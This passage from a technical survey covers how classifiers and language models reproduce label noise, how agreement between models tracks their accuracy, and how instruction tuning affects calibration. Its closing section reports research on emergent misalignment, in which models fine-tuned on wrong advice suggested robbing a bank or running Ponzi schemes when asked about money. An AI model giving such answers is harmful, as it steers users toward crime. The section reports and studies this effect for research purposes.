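| Vote of 31 samplers | 1.0% | 30.4% | 31 |
| Distilled student, ideal case | 0% | 30% | 1 |

The proven guarantees are weaker than these ideal figures. To bring the vote's error against the true classes down to 1%, the theorem requires 16 × ln(3/0.01)/γ² teachers, or about 570 at a margin of 0.4. This number allows for teachers that are only approximately right. For distillation, the student's family of classifiers must include the best possible one. Random labelling also needs roughly 1/γ² times as many new inputs as labelling by vote, or about six times as many at this margin. The guarantee requires a pool of teachers because a single sampler always gives the same answer for the same photograph, so its mistakes follow a fixed pattern that a flexible student might learn.

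Kaplun and colleagues tested both versions with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, after giving 20% of the images wrong labels that depended on their class. The students trained on CIFAR-5m, a collection of five million images that resemble those in CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| One teacher | 81.3% |
| Vote of ten teachers | 87.8% |
| Student of one teacher | 86.8% |
| Student of ten teachers, one chosen at random per image | 90.0% |
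| Student of ten teachers, labels by vote | 90.2% |

The single teacher's accuracy is close to the 80% of an ideal sampler. The vote improves on this, but by less than it would if the networks made independent mistakes. If each of ten networks repeated the noise on a random 20% of images, the noise would still make about 2% of the vote's answers wrong. Ten teachers trained on clean labels reached 93.4%, so the noise seems to have lowered the vote's accuracy by more than 2 percentage points. The networks probably shared some mistakes, since Kaplun and colleagues trained them on overlapping data, or on the same data with different random starting points. The pointwise claim, which concerns fresh data, may therefore hold only roughly when a developer reuses one data set.

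A teacher can also give its student probabilities instead of single labels. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) analyses how this affects the student's training. Suppose the student already gives a cat the correct 70% probability of "animal". Under cross-entropy, an "animal" label then pushes its score for "animal" up by 0.3 and an "object" label pushes it down by 0.7, so the pushes cancel only on average. A label of "70% animal" produces no push, so training settles with less random fluctuation. The proof assumes that the student can represent the true probabilities, and the benefit shrinks as the teacher's estimates get worse. A pool of samplers could estimate these probabilities from the share of its members that choose each label.

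### Benign and tempered overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues classify training methods by the error they approach as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best possible, tempered if it levels off between the best possible and random guessing, and catastrophic if it is no better than guessing. If there are two possible labels and each is flipped 30% of the time, the best possible error on new noisy labels is 30% and guessing gives 50%. A conditional sampler has an error of 42%, so its overfitting is tempered.

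If a method can learn the true classes, feature calibration implies tempered overfitting, because the method outputs wrong labels as often as they occur in the training data. But overfitting can be tempered without feature calibration. A three-neighbour vote has an error of 38.6% in this example, which is tempered, but it outputs the wrong label for 21.6% of inputs rather than the 30% that feature calibration predicts. The three categories of overfitting describe only the total error, whereas feature calibration also predicts which groups of inputs the errors fall on.

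Nikolaou explains the difference between benign and tempered methods by separating the noise a model stores from the noise that reaches its outputs on new inputs. Every interpolating model stores the same amount because it has fitted the same labels, about 0.6 bits per training example in his artificial two-label task. He then measured how unpredictable the output for a new input is when the training set is redrawn, and found 0.64 bits for the nearest-neighbour rule and 0.007 bits for memorize-and-smooth. A fully connected network with 512 units became more sensitive to the noise as its training set grew from 256 to 4,096 examples. Its error rose from 5.1 to 7.5 percentage points above the best possible error. A perfect sampler's error would be 10 points above it.

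A single setting can determine which kind of overfitting occurs. In *Overfitting Regimes of Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators*, Barzilai, Kornowski and Shamir (2025) study a vote among all training examples, each weighted by 1/r^β, where r is its distance from the new input. The weight becomes infinite at zero distance, so the method fits every training label for any β. In d dimensions, the weight of the i-th nearest example is roughly proportional to 1/i^(β/d), which leads to three cases.

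- If β is greater than d, a few near neighbours decide the vote and overfitting is tempered. At β = 2d the weights are roughly 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. All those after the first add up to only 0.64, so in this approximation the nearest neighbour always wins.
- If β equals d, the weights are roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. More and more neighbours count as the data grow, the noise averages out and overfitting is benign.
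- If β is less than d, distant examples outweigh near ones. For some true patterns the error then stays above a fixed level however little noise there is, which Barzilai and colleagues call catastrophic.

Benign overfitting therefore requires one exact value of β. In the tempered case, the proven upper bound on the error against the true classes is close to proportional to the noise rate, but the lower bound is only some power of that rate. The theorem therefore does not rule out methods that repeat much less noise than they fitted, and it does not prove feature calibration.

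### What is proved for neural networks

Similar cases arise in idealized networks. In *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) study fully connected networks as width, and then depth, goes to infinity. They prove that the activation function, the simple formula applied at each unit, determines which classifier results. Some activation functions produce the nearest-neighbour rule, which is a sampler. Others produce a vote weighted by a power of the distance, which is benign when the power equals the number of dimensions. With the standard ReLU, the network in this limit gives every new input the most common label in the training set.

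That limit cannot explain the cat experiment, because about 57% of the noisy training labels are "animal", so the infinite ReLU network would label every new photograph "animal", including photographs of trucks. Infinitely wide ReLU networks of ordinary depth are more realistic. Mallinar and colleagues calculate that these networks overfit in a tempered way when predicting numbers, but that the noise adds an error of only about 1/d of its variance, as with the Laplace kernel. The researchers suggest that classification may be more sensitive to noise than predicting numbers is.

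Proofs for finite networks cover other parts of the question. Harel and colleagues prove an error rate exactly equal to a sampler's, but for networks with binary weights that are not trained by gradient descent. *Deep lifts* (2026) covers networks that predict numbers after an adversary has changed a share of the training labels by a limited amount. Its upper bound on the error levels off at roughly that share times the network's width. This limits the harm wrong labels can cause but doesn't prove that they must cause that much.

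*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?* (2025) analyses gradient descent for a two-layer network on idealized data with a weak signal. Ordinary training memorizes noise in the data, and the test error provably stays above a fixed positive level. Adding label noise to the training updates suppresses this memorization. The result shows that memorized noise can do lasting harm to test accuracy, but it does not show that outputs on new inputs follow the label proportions.

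None of these proofs covers a WideResNet trained on photographs in the usual way. Nakkiran and Bansal suggest, by analogy, that such a network behaves loosely like the nearest-neighbour rule, with distances measured in an internal representation where cats lie near other cats and far from dogs. This would explain why the match depends on which features the network can learn. They list making this idea precise as an open problem.

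*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) proposes, based on tests on CIFAR-10, that large image networks with competitive accuracy gain nothing from early stopping, even with extensive label noise. But if fitted noise reappears at its full rate, stopping before the network fits it should help, as it did in the experiments of Mallinar and colleagues. Existing proofs for shallow networks also support early stopping. The 2026 experiments used a squared loss and 1,500 passes through the data, without augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so the disagreement may come from the training setup.

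## Agreement between separately trained models as an estimate of accuracy

Feature calibration compares a model's outputs with the labels in the data. A second conjecture by Nakkiran and Bansal compares the outputs of two models with each other. Suppose the same method trains two models, f₁ and f₂, on separate training sets of the same size. On new inputs, the two should agree with each other about as often as either agrees with the recorded label:

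probability that f₁(x) = f₂(x) ≈ probability that f₁(x) = y.

The accuracy of two classifiers does not by itself determine how often they agree. If each has 50% accuracy on a ten-class task, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, they would agree on only 28% of inputs, by the same formula as for 50% label noise. If they made identical mistakes, they would agree on every input. The conjecture predicts that they agree on about 50% of inputs, which matches their accuracy.

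### Swapping the label for a second model's output

The conjecture is a case of distributional generalization with a single test function. For a fixed f₁, the test takes an input and a label and returns 1 if f₁ assigns that label to the input, and 0 otherwise. Its average over pairs (x, y) from the data source is the accuracy of f₁. Its average over pairs (x, f₂(x)) is the rate at which the models agree. If the outputs of f₂ resemble the recorded labels closely enough for this test, the two averages are equal.

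Feature calibration would justify the swap if the outputs of f₁ were themselves a learnable feature. The two averages would then differ by at most α, the error of a new model trained to copy f₁, including its mistakes. Because α could be large, the agreement conjecture is a separate claim. Nakkiran and Bansal prove it only for the nearest-neighbour rule, under a stronger regularity condition than before.

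If the conjecture holds, a developer can estimate accuracy on new inputs without labeling them, by running both models on the inputs and counting how often their outputs match. This estimates how often a model would match labels of the same quality as the training labels. In the idealized cat example, two independent samplers agree with each other on 58% of new cats, and each agrees with new noisy labels at the same rate, but each gives the true class for 70% of cats.

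### Tests, and two explanations that fail

Nakkiran and Bansal trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on non-overlapping samples of up to 25,000 images from CIFAR-10 and from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They also tested an image kernel on CIFAR-10, and Gaussian and Laplace kernels on small pictures of clothing. They tested decision trees on 92 classification tasks from the UCI repository, a public collection of data sets. For each task, they trained two trees on separate 40% portions of the examples, compared them on the remaining 20%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

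Agreement was close to accuracy in all these settings, including those where the classifiers were often wrong. Some of the kernel results deviated slightly.

Nakkiran and Bansal found evidence against one possible explanation for why two models agree about as often as each is correct. Under this explanation, every model classifies easy inputs correctly and picks a class at random for hard ones. With ten classes, a model would match the true label on 10% of hard inputs and another model's prediction on 10%, so agreement would equal accuracy. Nakkiran and Bansal trained 100 networks on random sets of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured the share of networks that classified each test image correctly. If the explanation were right, these shares would cluster at 100% and 10%, but they did not.

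A looser explanation is that agreement equals accuracy on each input, without a strict split. Nakkiran and Bansal tested this with 5,000 pairs of kernel classifiers, each trained on 1,000 images. Averaged over all test images, accuracy and agreement differed by only 0.008, but the absolute difference on individual images averaged 0.133. Agreement is higher than accuracy on some images, for example when most classifiers make the same mistake, and lower on others. Nakkiran and Bansal left open why these differences nearly cancel on average.

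### Varying only the randomness of training

The original procedure needs a second labelled training set, which a developer could have used to measure accuracy directly. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, removed this requirement by training both networks on the same data and varying only the random starting weights or the order of the examples. The networks disagreed almost as often as they erred, even though one would expect networks trained this way to make much the same mistakes.

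The table gives averages over 100 ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the examples only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When the models share training data, disagreement underestimates the error by about 3 percentage points here. Across experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers, the error of such models was typically between 1 and 1.3 times their disagreement. Disagreement also tracked the small changes in error from changing the batch size or the network's width or depth.

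### Why calibration makes the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues use the term "generalization disagreement equality" to mean that, on average over training runs, two models disagree as often as a single model errs. They prove that the equality holds if the ensemble of all models the training method could produce is calibrated class by class. This means that among the inputs that a share q of the models assign to a given class, a share q belong to that class.

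With two classes, the proof takes three steps.

1. Group the inputs by the share q of models that output the first class.
2. Two randomly chosen models disagree on an input in the group with probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
3. By calibration, a share q of the group belongs to the first class, and a model errs on these inputs with probability 1 − q. The remaining 1 − q belong to the second class, and a model errs on them with probability q. The average error is again 2q(1 − q).

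The agreement rate and accuracy are equal in every group and therefore overall. For example, in a set of 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, 95% of the models might output "cat" for each photograph in a group of 800, and 60% might do so for each of the other 200.

| Photographs | Models that output "cat" | True cats, if calibrated | Disagreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 95% | 760 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
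| 200 | 60% | 120 | 48% | 48% |
| All 1,000 | | 880 | 17.2% | 17.2% |

The example also shows how error and disagreement rates can differ on single inputs but match on average. In the first group, a model errs on any given cat with probability 5% and on any given dog with probability 95%, while two models disagree on any given input with probability 9.5%. Averaged over the group's 760 cats and 40 dogs, the error rate is also 9.5%.

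For tasks with more than two classes, a weaker condition that pools the classes is enough. If that condition fails, average error and average disagreement differ by at most the pooled calibration error. This bound was loose in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where it allowed differences of 4 to 10 percentage points and the actual differences were 1 to 3. The theorem concerns averages over many training runs, but a single pair of networks usually gives a good estimate. Jiang and colleagues consider this surprising, since an ensemble of only two networks is badly calibrated.

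### The objection that the proof assumes its conclusion

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, argue that the theorem follows almost immediately from its assumption. Accuracy is the average, over inputs, of the share of models that output the true label. The rate of agreement is the average, over inputs, of the share that match the output of one randomly chosen model. Pooled calibration requires these two shares to have the same distribution over inputs, so their averages must be equal.

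They also object that the method is circular in practice. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and someone with those labels could measure the error directly. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) gives a later derivation that starts from a result about bias and variance, but it also relies on calibrated ensembles and so has the same problem.

Suppose the models from the worked example classify photographs from a different source. They output the same labels in the same proportions as before, but only 640 of the first 800 photographs are cats. The error rises to 28% while disagreement stays at 17.2%, so the unlabelled photographs alone would not reveal the change.

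Kirsch and Gal trained 25 WideResNets on CIFAR-10 to see how calibration behaves in real networks. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. On both datasets, calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was markedly worse on CINIC-10. Even so, the difference between error and disagreement levelled off, and error rose almost linearly with disagreement. This is stronger evidence against calibration as the reason disagreement tracks error than against using disagreement as a rough guide to error.

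In the published version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledged the circularity after reading a preprint of the critique. They replied that calibration can probably be assumed when the new data come from the same source as the training data. Their measurements make this plausible, but this is also the case in which a developer can most easily set aside labelled examples instead.

Their results under distribution shift are mixed. They trained ResNet-50 networks on one of four kinds of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately except when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs. Nakkiran and Bansal had already limited their conjecture to data from the same distribution as the training data.

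### Shared errors among language models

Developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots, also use agreement as a sign of correctness. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes a method that measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. But the equality between agreement and accuracy concerns models trained alike, while language models come from different companies and vary in accuracy. If they share more errors than the equality implies, agreement will overstate their accuracy.

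If agreement between two equally accurate models equals their accuracy, the models must share many errors. They must give the same wrong answer as often as the first is right and the second is wrong. Finding more shared errors than chance would produce is therefore not evidence against the equality.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from 2024 or earlier on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

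These rates exclude questions that at least one model got right, so they do not test the equality directly. Kim and colleagues' regression of overall agreement on the four-option questions allows an approximate comparison for models from different companies.

| Pair of models | Accuracy of each | Agreement if errors were independent | Agreement under the equality | Fitted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
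| Average accuracy | about 72% | 54% | 72% | 69% |
| One standard deviation more accurate | about 83% | 70% | 83% | 86% |

The average pair of models agrees slightly less often than the equality predicts. The more accurate pair agrees slightly more often, so for strong models, agreement would overstate accuracy by a few percentage points on these questions. Both pairs agree far more often than they would if their errors were independent.

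True-or-false claims give a similar result. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models with downloadable weights. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

share of false claims that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

On average, 13.3% of the false claims were accepted by both models in a pair, and the correlation between the two models' decisions on these claims was 0.25. If both models err equally often, these figures imply that each accepts about 29% of false claims. If agreement also equaled accuracy on the false claims alone, both models would accept about 14% of them, close to the measured rate.

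Agreement can still be a poor guide to whether a particular claim is true. Gorbett and colleagues found that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Choosing models from different families did not help much. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activations, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

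Adding more models does not remove the shared errors either. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.1% to 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and the models did not necessarily give the same wrong answers.

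Correlations are higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This does not establish that the models share mistakes, because two ideal forecasters would give the same probabilities and so have identical errors.

The equality fails badly when both answers come from the same language model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 answers from GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to each of a series of graduate-level science questions. On average, the most common answer to a question made up 89% of the 50, so two random answers to the same question would agree at least 0.89² ≈ 79% of the time. The most common answer was correct for only 48% of the questions.

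## How closely language models match the distribution of their training text

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software generates text by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. During pretraining, developers minimize the model's cross-entropy loss on a large collection of text, which raises the probability it gives to the tokens that actually come next. The result is rarely an interpolating model, because the same opening words can continue in many ways and developers usually stop before the model has memorized the text. Feature calibration assumes a model that has fitted every label and outputs one label per input, so it doesn't apply directly. But because a language model outputs probabilities, we can still compare its distribution over kinds of answer with the distribution in the source text.

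### Grouping sampled answers by meaning

Comparing exact wordings would be of little use, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore group answers before comparing them. For each question, they do the following:

1. Sample 50 answers from the model.
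2. Group the answers by meaning.
3. Take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence.
4. Check whether the largest group has the same meaning as the reference answer.

A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Across questions where 70% of its answers agree, for example, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time. By this measure, GPT-4.1 was badly overconfident in Ding's test, since its answers agreed far more often than they were right.

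The general definition works for any grouping. Let B be a function that assigns each answer to one of a finite number of classes. For a question x, the probability of a class is the total probability of all the answers in it. Let k* be the most probable class and y the reference answer. The model is calibrated relative to B if, for every confidence level c,

probability that y belongs to k*, among questions where k* has probability c = c.

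The same model can be calibrated for one grouping and not for another.

Calibration is a weaker condition than matching the source on each question. Suppose the source always gives "Paris" as the capital of France and the model does so 70% of the time. The total variation distance for that question is 0.3, but the model can still be calibrated if its top answer is right for 70% of the questions where it has 70% confidence. Calibration also does not depend on how the model divides the other 30% among wrong answers. A stricter version covers the probability of every class, but Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect it to hold in general, and it is impractical to estimate with many classes.

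### Why pretraining might produce calibration

Suppose a model has 70% confidence on some set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. A simple change would lower its loss: multiply the probability of every answer in the top class by a factor r, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. With confidence c and accuracy a, the average loss changes by

ln(1 − c + cr) − a ln r.

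At r = 1, which leaves the model unchanged, the slope of this expression is c − a. A slightly smaller r therefore helps an overconfident model, a slightly larger r helps an underconfident one, and neither change helps if c = a. In the example, the best choice is r ≈ 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 60%.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general form of this result: for any grouping, a model is calibrated if and only if no change of this kind lowers its loss, even if r can depend on the confidence. They also prove an approximate version, in which such changes can lower a nearly calibrated model's loss only slightly.

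The next step is to assume that pretraining has already found every such improvement that the model could easily learn. This is fairly plausible because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible overall. The closest theorem covers an idealized case, in which training finds the lowest loss among networks slightly larger than those needed to represent the changes. It is less clear that ordinary training would correct small errors, since in the example a calibration error of 10 percentage points raises the average loss by only 0.023 per answer.

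The last step concerns which changes are easy to learn, and the proof covers only part of it. A language model can't rescale whole answers, only the probabilities of the next token. Nakkiran and colleagues show that the right adjustment is to multiply each next-token probability by

1 + (r − 1)g,

and rescale, where g is the probability that the answer ends up in the top class if it continues with that token. Take a question for which "Paris" is the top class, with the figures above. If the first token is "Paris", g is 1 and the factor is 0.64. If it is "Lyon", g is 0 and the factor is 1. The token "The" leaves the answer open, so g is still 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. Rescaling divides everything by 0.75, which makes "Paris" less likely and "Lyon" more likely, and leaves "The" where it was.

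To make this adjustment, the model must estimate g at each point, including before the first token. This requires an estimate of what its own answer will be, but not knowledge of the right answer. The theorem shows that a small circuit could then compute the new probabilities, but not that training would find that circuit.

A base model, one that has had only pretraining, should be calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. This should be possible for short factual answers but hard when the model reasons at length first, because the final answer depends on the reasoning.

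Strictly, the argument also requires the test questions to come from the same source as the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining text is so large and varied that a model behaves as if it had been trained on each set of questions. They would not expect a model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

### Calibration errors in base and instruction-tuned models

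The study's 650-plus tests covered models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). Each prompt included five example answers to show the model whether to respond with a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics, a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the final answer). Where the wording could vary, another language model extracted the core answers and, outside mathematics, grouped them.

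Nearly all the base models, including ones with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated on all four sets when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. The table gives calibration errors on OpenMathInstruct-2. Calibration error is roughly the average difference between confidence and accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

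| Model | Base, phrase | Base, sentence | Base, chain of thought | Tuned, phrase | Tuned, sentence | Tuned, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.086 | 0.527 | 0.209 | 0.090 |

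The "tuned" columns show instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. An error of 0.94 means that the model gave nearly the same answer every time and was almost always wrong. These extreme figures may depend partly on filtering, because the researchers discarded responses in which some models, especially Qwen models, reasoned at length even when asked for a phrase.

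Chain of thought made the base models underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100% of the samples. If 60% of the samples for each question give the right answer and the rest are scattered, the most common answer is always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. Raising the probability of that answer would lower the loss, but to do this the model would have to predict its final answer before it had done the reasoning.

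Chain of thought reduced calibration error for the tuned models in the table. That may only reflect better accuracy, since an overconfident model's calibration error cannot exceed the share of questions it gets wrong.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Calibration errors were larger where the add-on predicted the distribution poorly, mainly for chain of thought and for the smallest model's sentence answers. This supports the mechanism, but the 15 data points come from one model family and one set of questions, and they don't rule out some other effect of long answers.

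### Why instruction tuning can break calibration

Instruction tuning usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the cross-entropy loss to example responses. Many developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. The theory predicts calibration only for cross-entropy training.

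Rewarding a model for correct answers encourages overconfidence. As with the noisy cat labels, a model that always gives the most likely answer is right more often than one that samples answers in proportion to their chances of being right, so the reward favours the best classifier over the conditional sampler. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a second reward to counteract this. A correct answer earns more if it agrees with the other answers sampled for the same question, and an incorrect one earns more if it disagrees with them.

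Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related versions of Mistral-7B and found that the one trained with DPO was markedly miscalibrated, while the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning did better. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) is less favourable to supervised fine-tuning. It reports that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, whichever instruction data the developers had used. The theory can accommodate this result because the exam questions do not come from the same source as the instruction data. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, Nakkiran and colleagues also attribute the loss of calibration to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general, whereas their 2025 abstract named reinforcement learning.

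Tuning can also make answers depend more on wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrased questions. The base model was already well calibrated on single paraphrases, while the chat model's answers varied more from one paraphrase to another.

These results depend on the sampling temperature. Nakkiran and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged; lower temperatures favour likely tokens. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) criticize confidence measures that fix the temperature in advance, and adjust it instead. Adjusting the temperature is sensible for producing usable confidence scores, but a test of the model's own distribution requires a temperature of 1.

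### Comparison with feature calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues summarize their theory as saying that models should match the true distribution for all features that are easy to learn. They note that feature calibration makes a very similar claim about interpolating classifiers, and that the exact relation between the two is unclear. The main differences are these:

| | Feature calibration | Semantic calibration |
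|---|---|---|
| Training | Fits every training label | Reaches a low loss on new text |
| Output | One label per input | Probabilities of sampled answers |
| Grouping | Classes of inputs | Classes of answers |
| What must be learnable | The class of an input | The model's own distribution over answer classes |

A model can be feature-calibrated without being calibrated, and vice versa. An interpolating network usually assigns a probability close to 100% to whatever label it outputs. The idealized cat network would then be feature-calibrated but overconfident, because its outputs agree with new noisy labels for only 58% of cats. A network that gave every cat a 70% probability of "animal" would be calibrated, but its most likely labels would not be feature-calibrated.

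The difference comes largely from when developers stop training. Language model developers stop before the loss on held-out text rises, while image classifier developers care more about the error rate and often continue even as the test loss gets worse. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) splits a network's calibration error on test data into its calibration error on the training set and the gap between the two. In its experiments, networks were typically calibrated on the training set, and the calibration gap was no larger than the gap between training and test error rates. A network that has fitted 30% label noise has zero training error and a large test error, so this limit still allows it to be badly miscalibrated on test data.

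### Wrong answers in the training data

Semantic calibration tests use questions with one right answer. Training a model on right and wrong answers in known proportions, as in the label noise experiments, tests more directly whether it matches its training distribution.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether small models reproduce the proportions of their training data by training them from scratch on mathematics problems. In the main experiment, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then compared the probability that the model gave the correct solution with the total probability it gave all the errors that the data generator could have produced. A model that reproduced the training proportions would give 50% to the correct solution and 50% to the errors combined.

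Models came close to matching the distribution of their training text when the wrong solutions in it all followed one consistent false rule. On new problems, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct solution a share of 49.3% to 50.7%. When the errors were random, that share was 54.5% to 56.8%. An 86-million-parameter model, tested on its training problems, also gave random errors less than their share of the training text when they outnumbered correct solutions.

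| Wrong solutions in the training data | Their share of the model's probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 43.7% |
| 66.7% | 55.1% |
| 80% | 63.9% |

A model can learn a consistent rule and apply it to new problems, but it cannot predict a random error from the problem. This fits the idea that models match what they can learn, but it does not explain why random errors appear less often than in the training text, and Krestnikov leaves the cause open. One consistent rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception, with a share of about 44% instead of 50%.

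Fine-tuning starts from a model that already gives mostly good answers. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, each from one of four fields, and varied the share of wrong answers. Each fine-tuned model then answered 100 new questions in the same field, and a language model graded the answers. The table gives the number of answers graded poor or dangerous after training with obviously wrong answers.

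| Wrong answers in the training data | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

The share of bad answers is mostly well below the share of wrong data in the training set. The paper's tables do not support the claim in its abstract that 10% to 25% wrong data dramatically degrades performance. Untuned GPT-4o gave four bad answers on code and none in the other fields, so the top two rows are close to the untuned model's results.

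These figures do not show whether GPT-4o's probabilities match its training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested it at temperature 0, which always selects the most likely next token. At that setting, a model that assigned 25% probability to wrong answers could still answer every question correctly, just as the best classifier predicts the correct label despite 30% label noise. The single pass through the data may also have been too little training to replace what GPT-4o had already learned.

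Reasoning errors had a more gradual effect in *Shape of Thought* (2025). A two-billion-parameter Gemma model became steadily less accurate at mathematics as the share of flawed solutions in its fine-tuning data rose from 25% to 100%.

### Emergent misalignment

Bad fine-tuning data can also change a model's answers to questions on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Researchers first found it in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions per subject. They tested the models on 44 prompts chosen to reveal harmful intentions. When asked for quick ways to get money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme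 and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice did not become misaligned.

Distributional generalization does not cover this case, because it compares a model's behavior on training inputs with its behavior on new inputs from the same source. For a model tuned on car advice, those would be new questions about cars. The tuning data contain no answers to questions about getting money, so the model has no proportions to reproduce, and neither a small gap nor feature calibration limits its answers to such questions.

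Models fine-tuned on the same data can give bad answers at very different rates on questions about the training topic and on unrelated prompts. When 90% of the financial advice in the fine-tuning data was obviously wrong, Ouyang and colleagues' models gave bad answers to 84 of 100 finance questions, but harmful answers to only 22.5% of unrelated prompts. When 50% was wrong, they gave bad answers to 10 of 100 finance questions and no harmful answers to unrelated prompts. Models tuned on bad code gave no harmful answers to unrelated prompts at any proportion of bad code.

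Wang and colleagues trace the effect to what GPT-4o learned in pretraining. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, associated with toxic characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and found stories about villains and domination. On this account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model imitate a kind of character that was already in its pretraining text.

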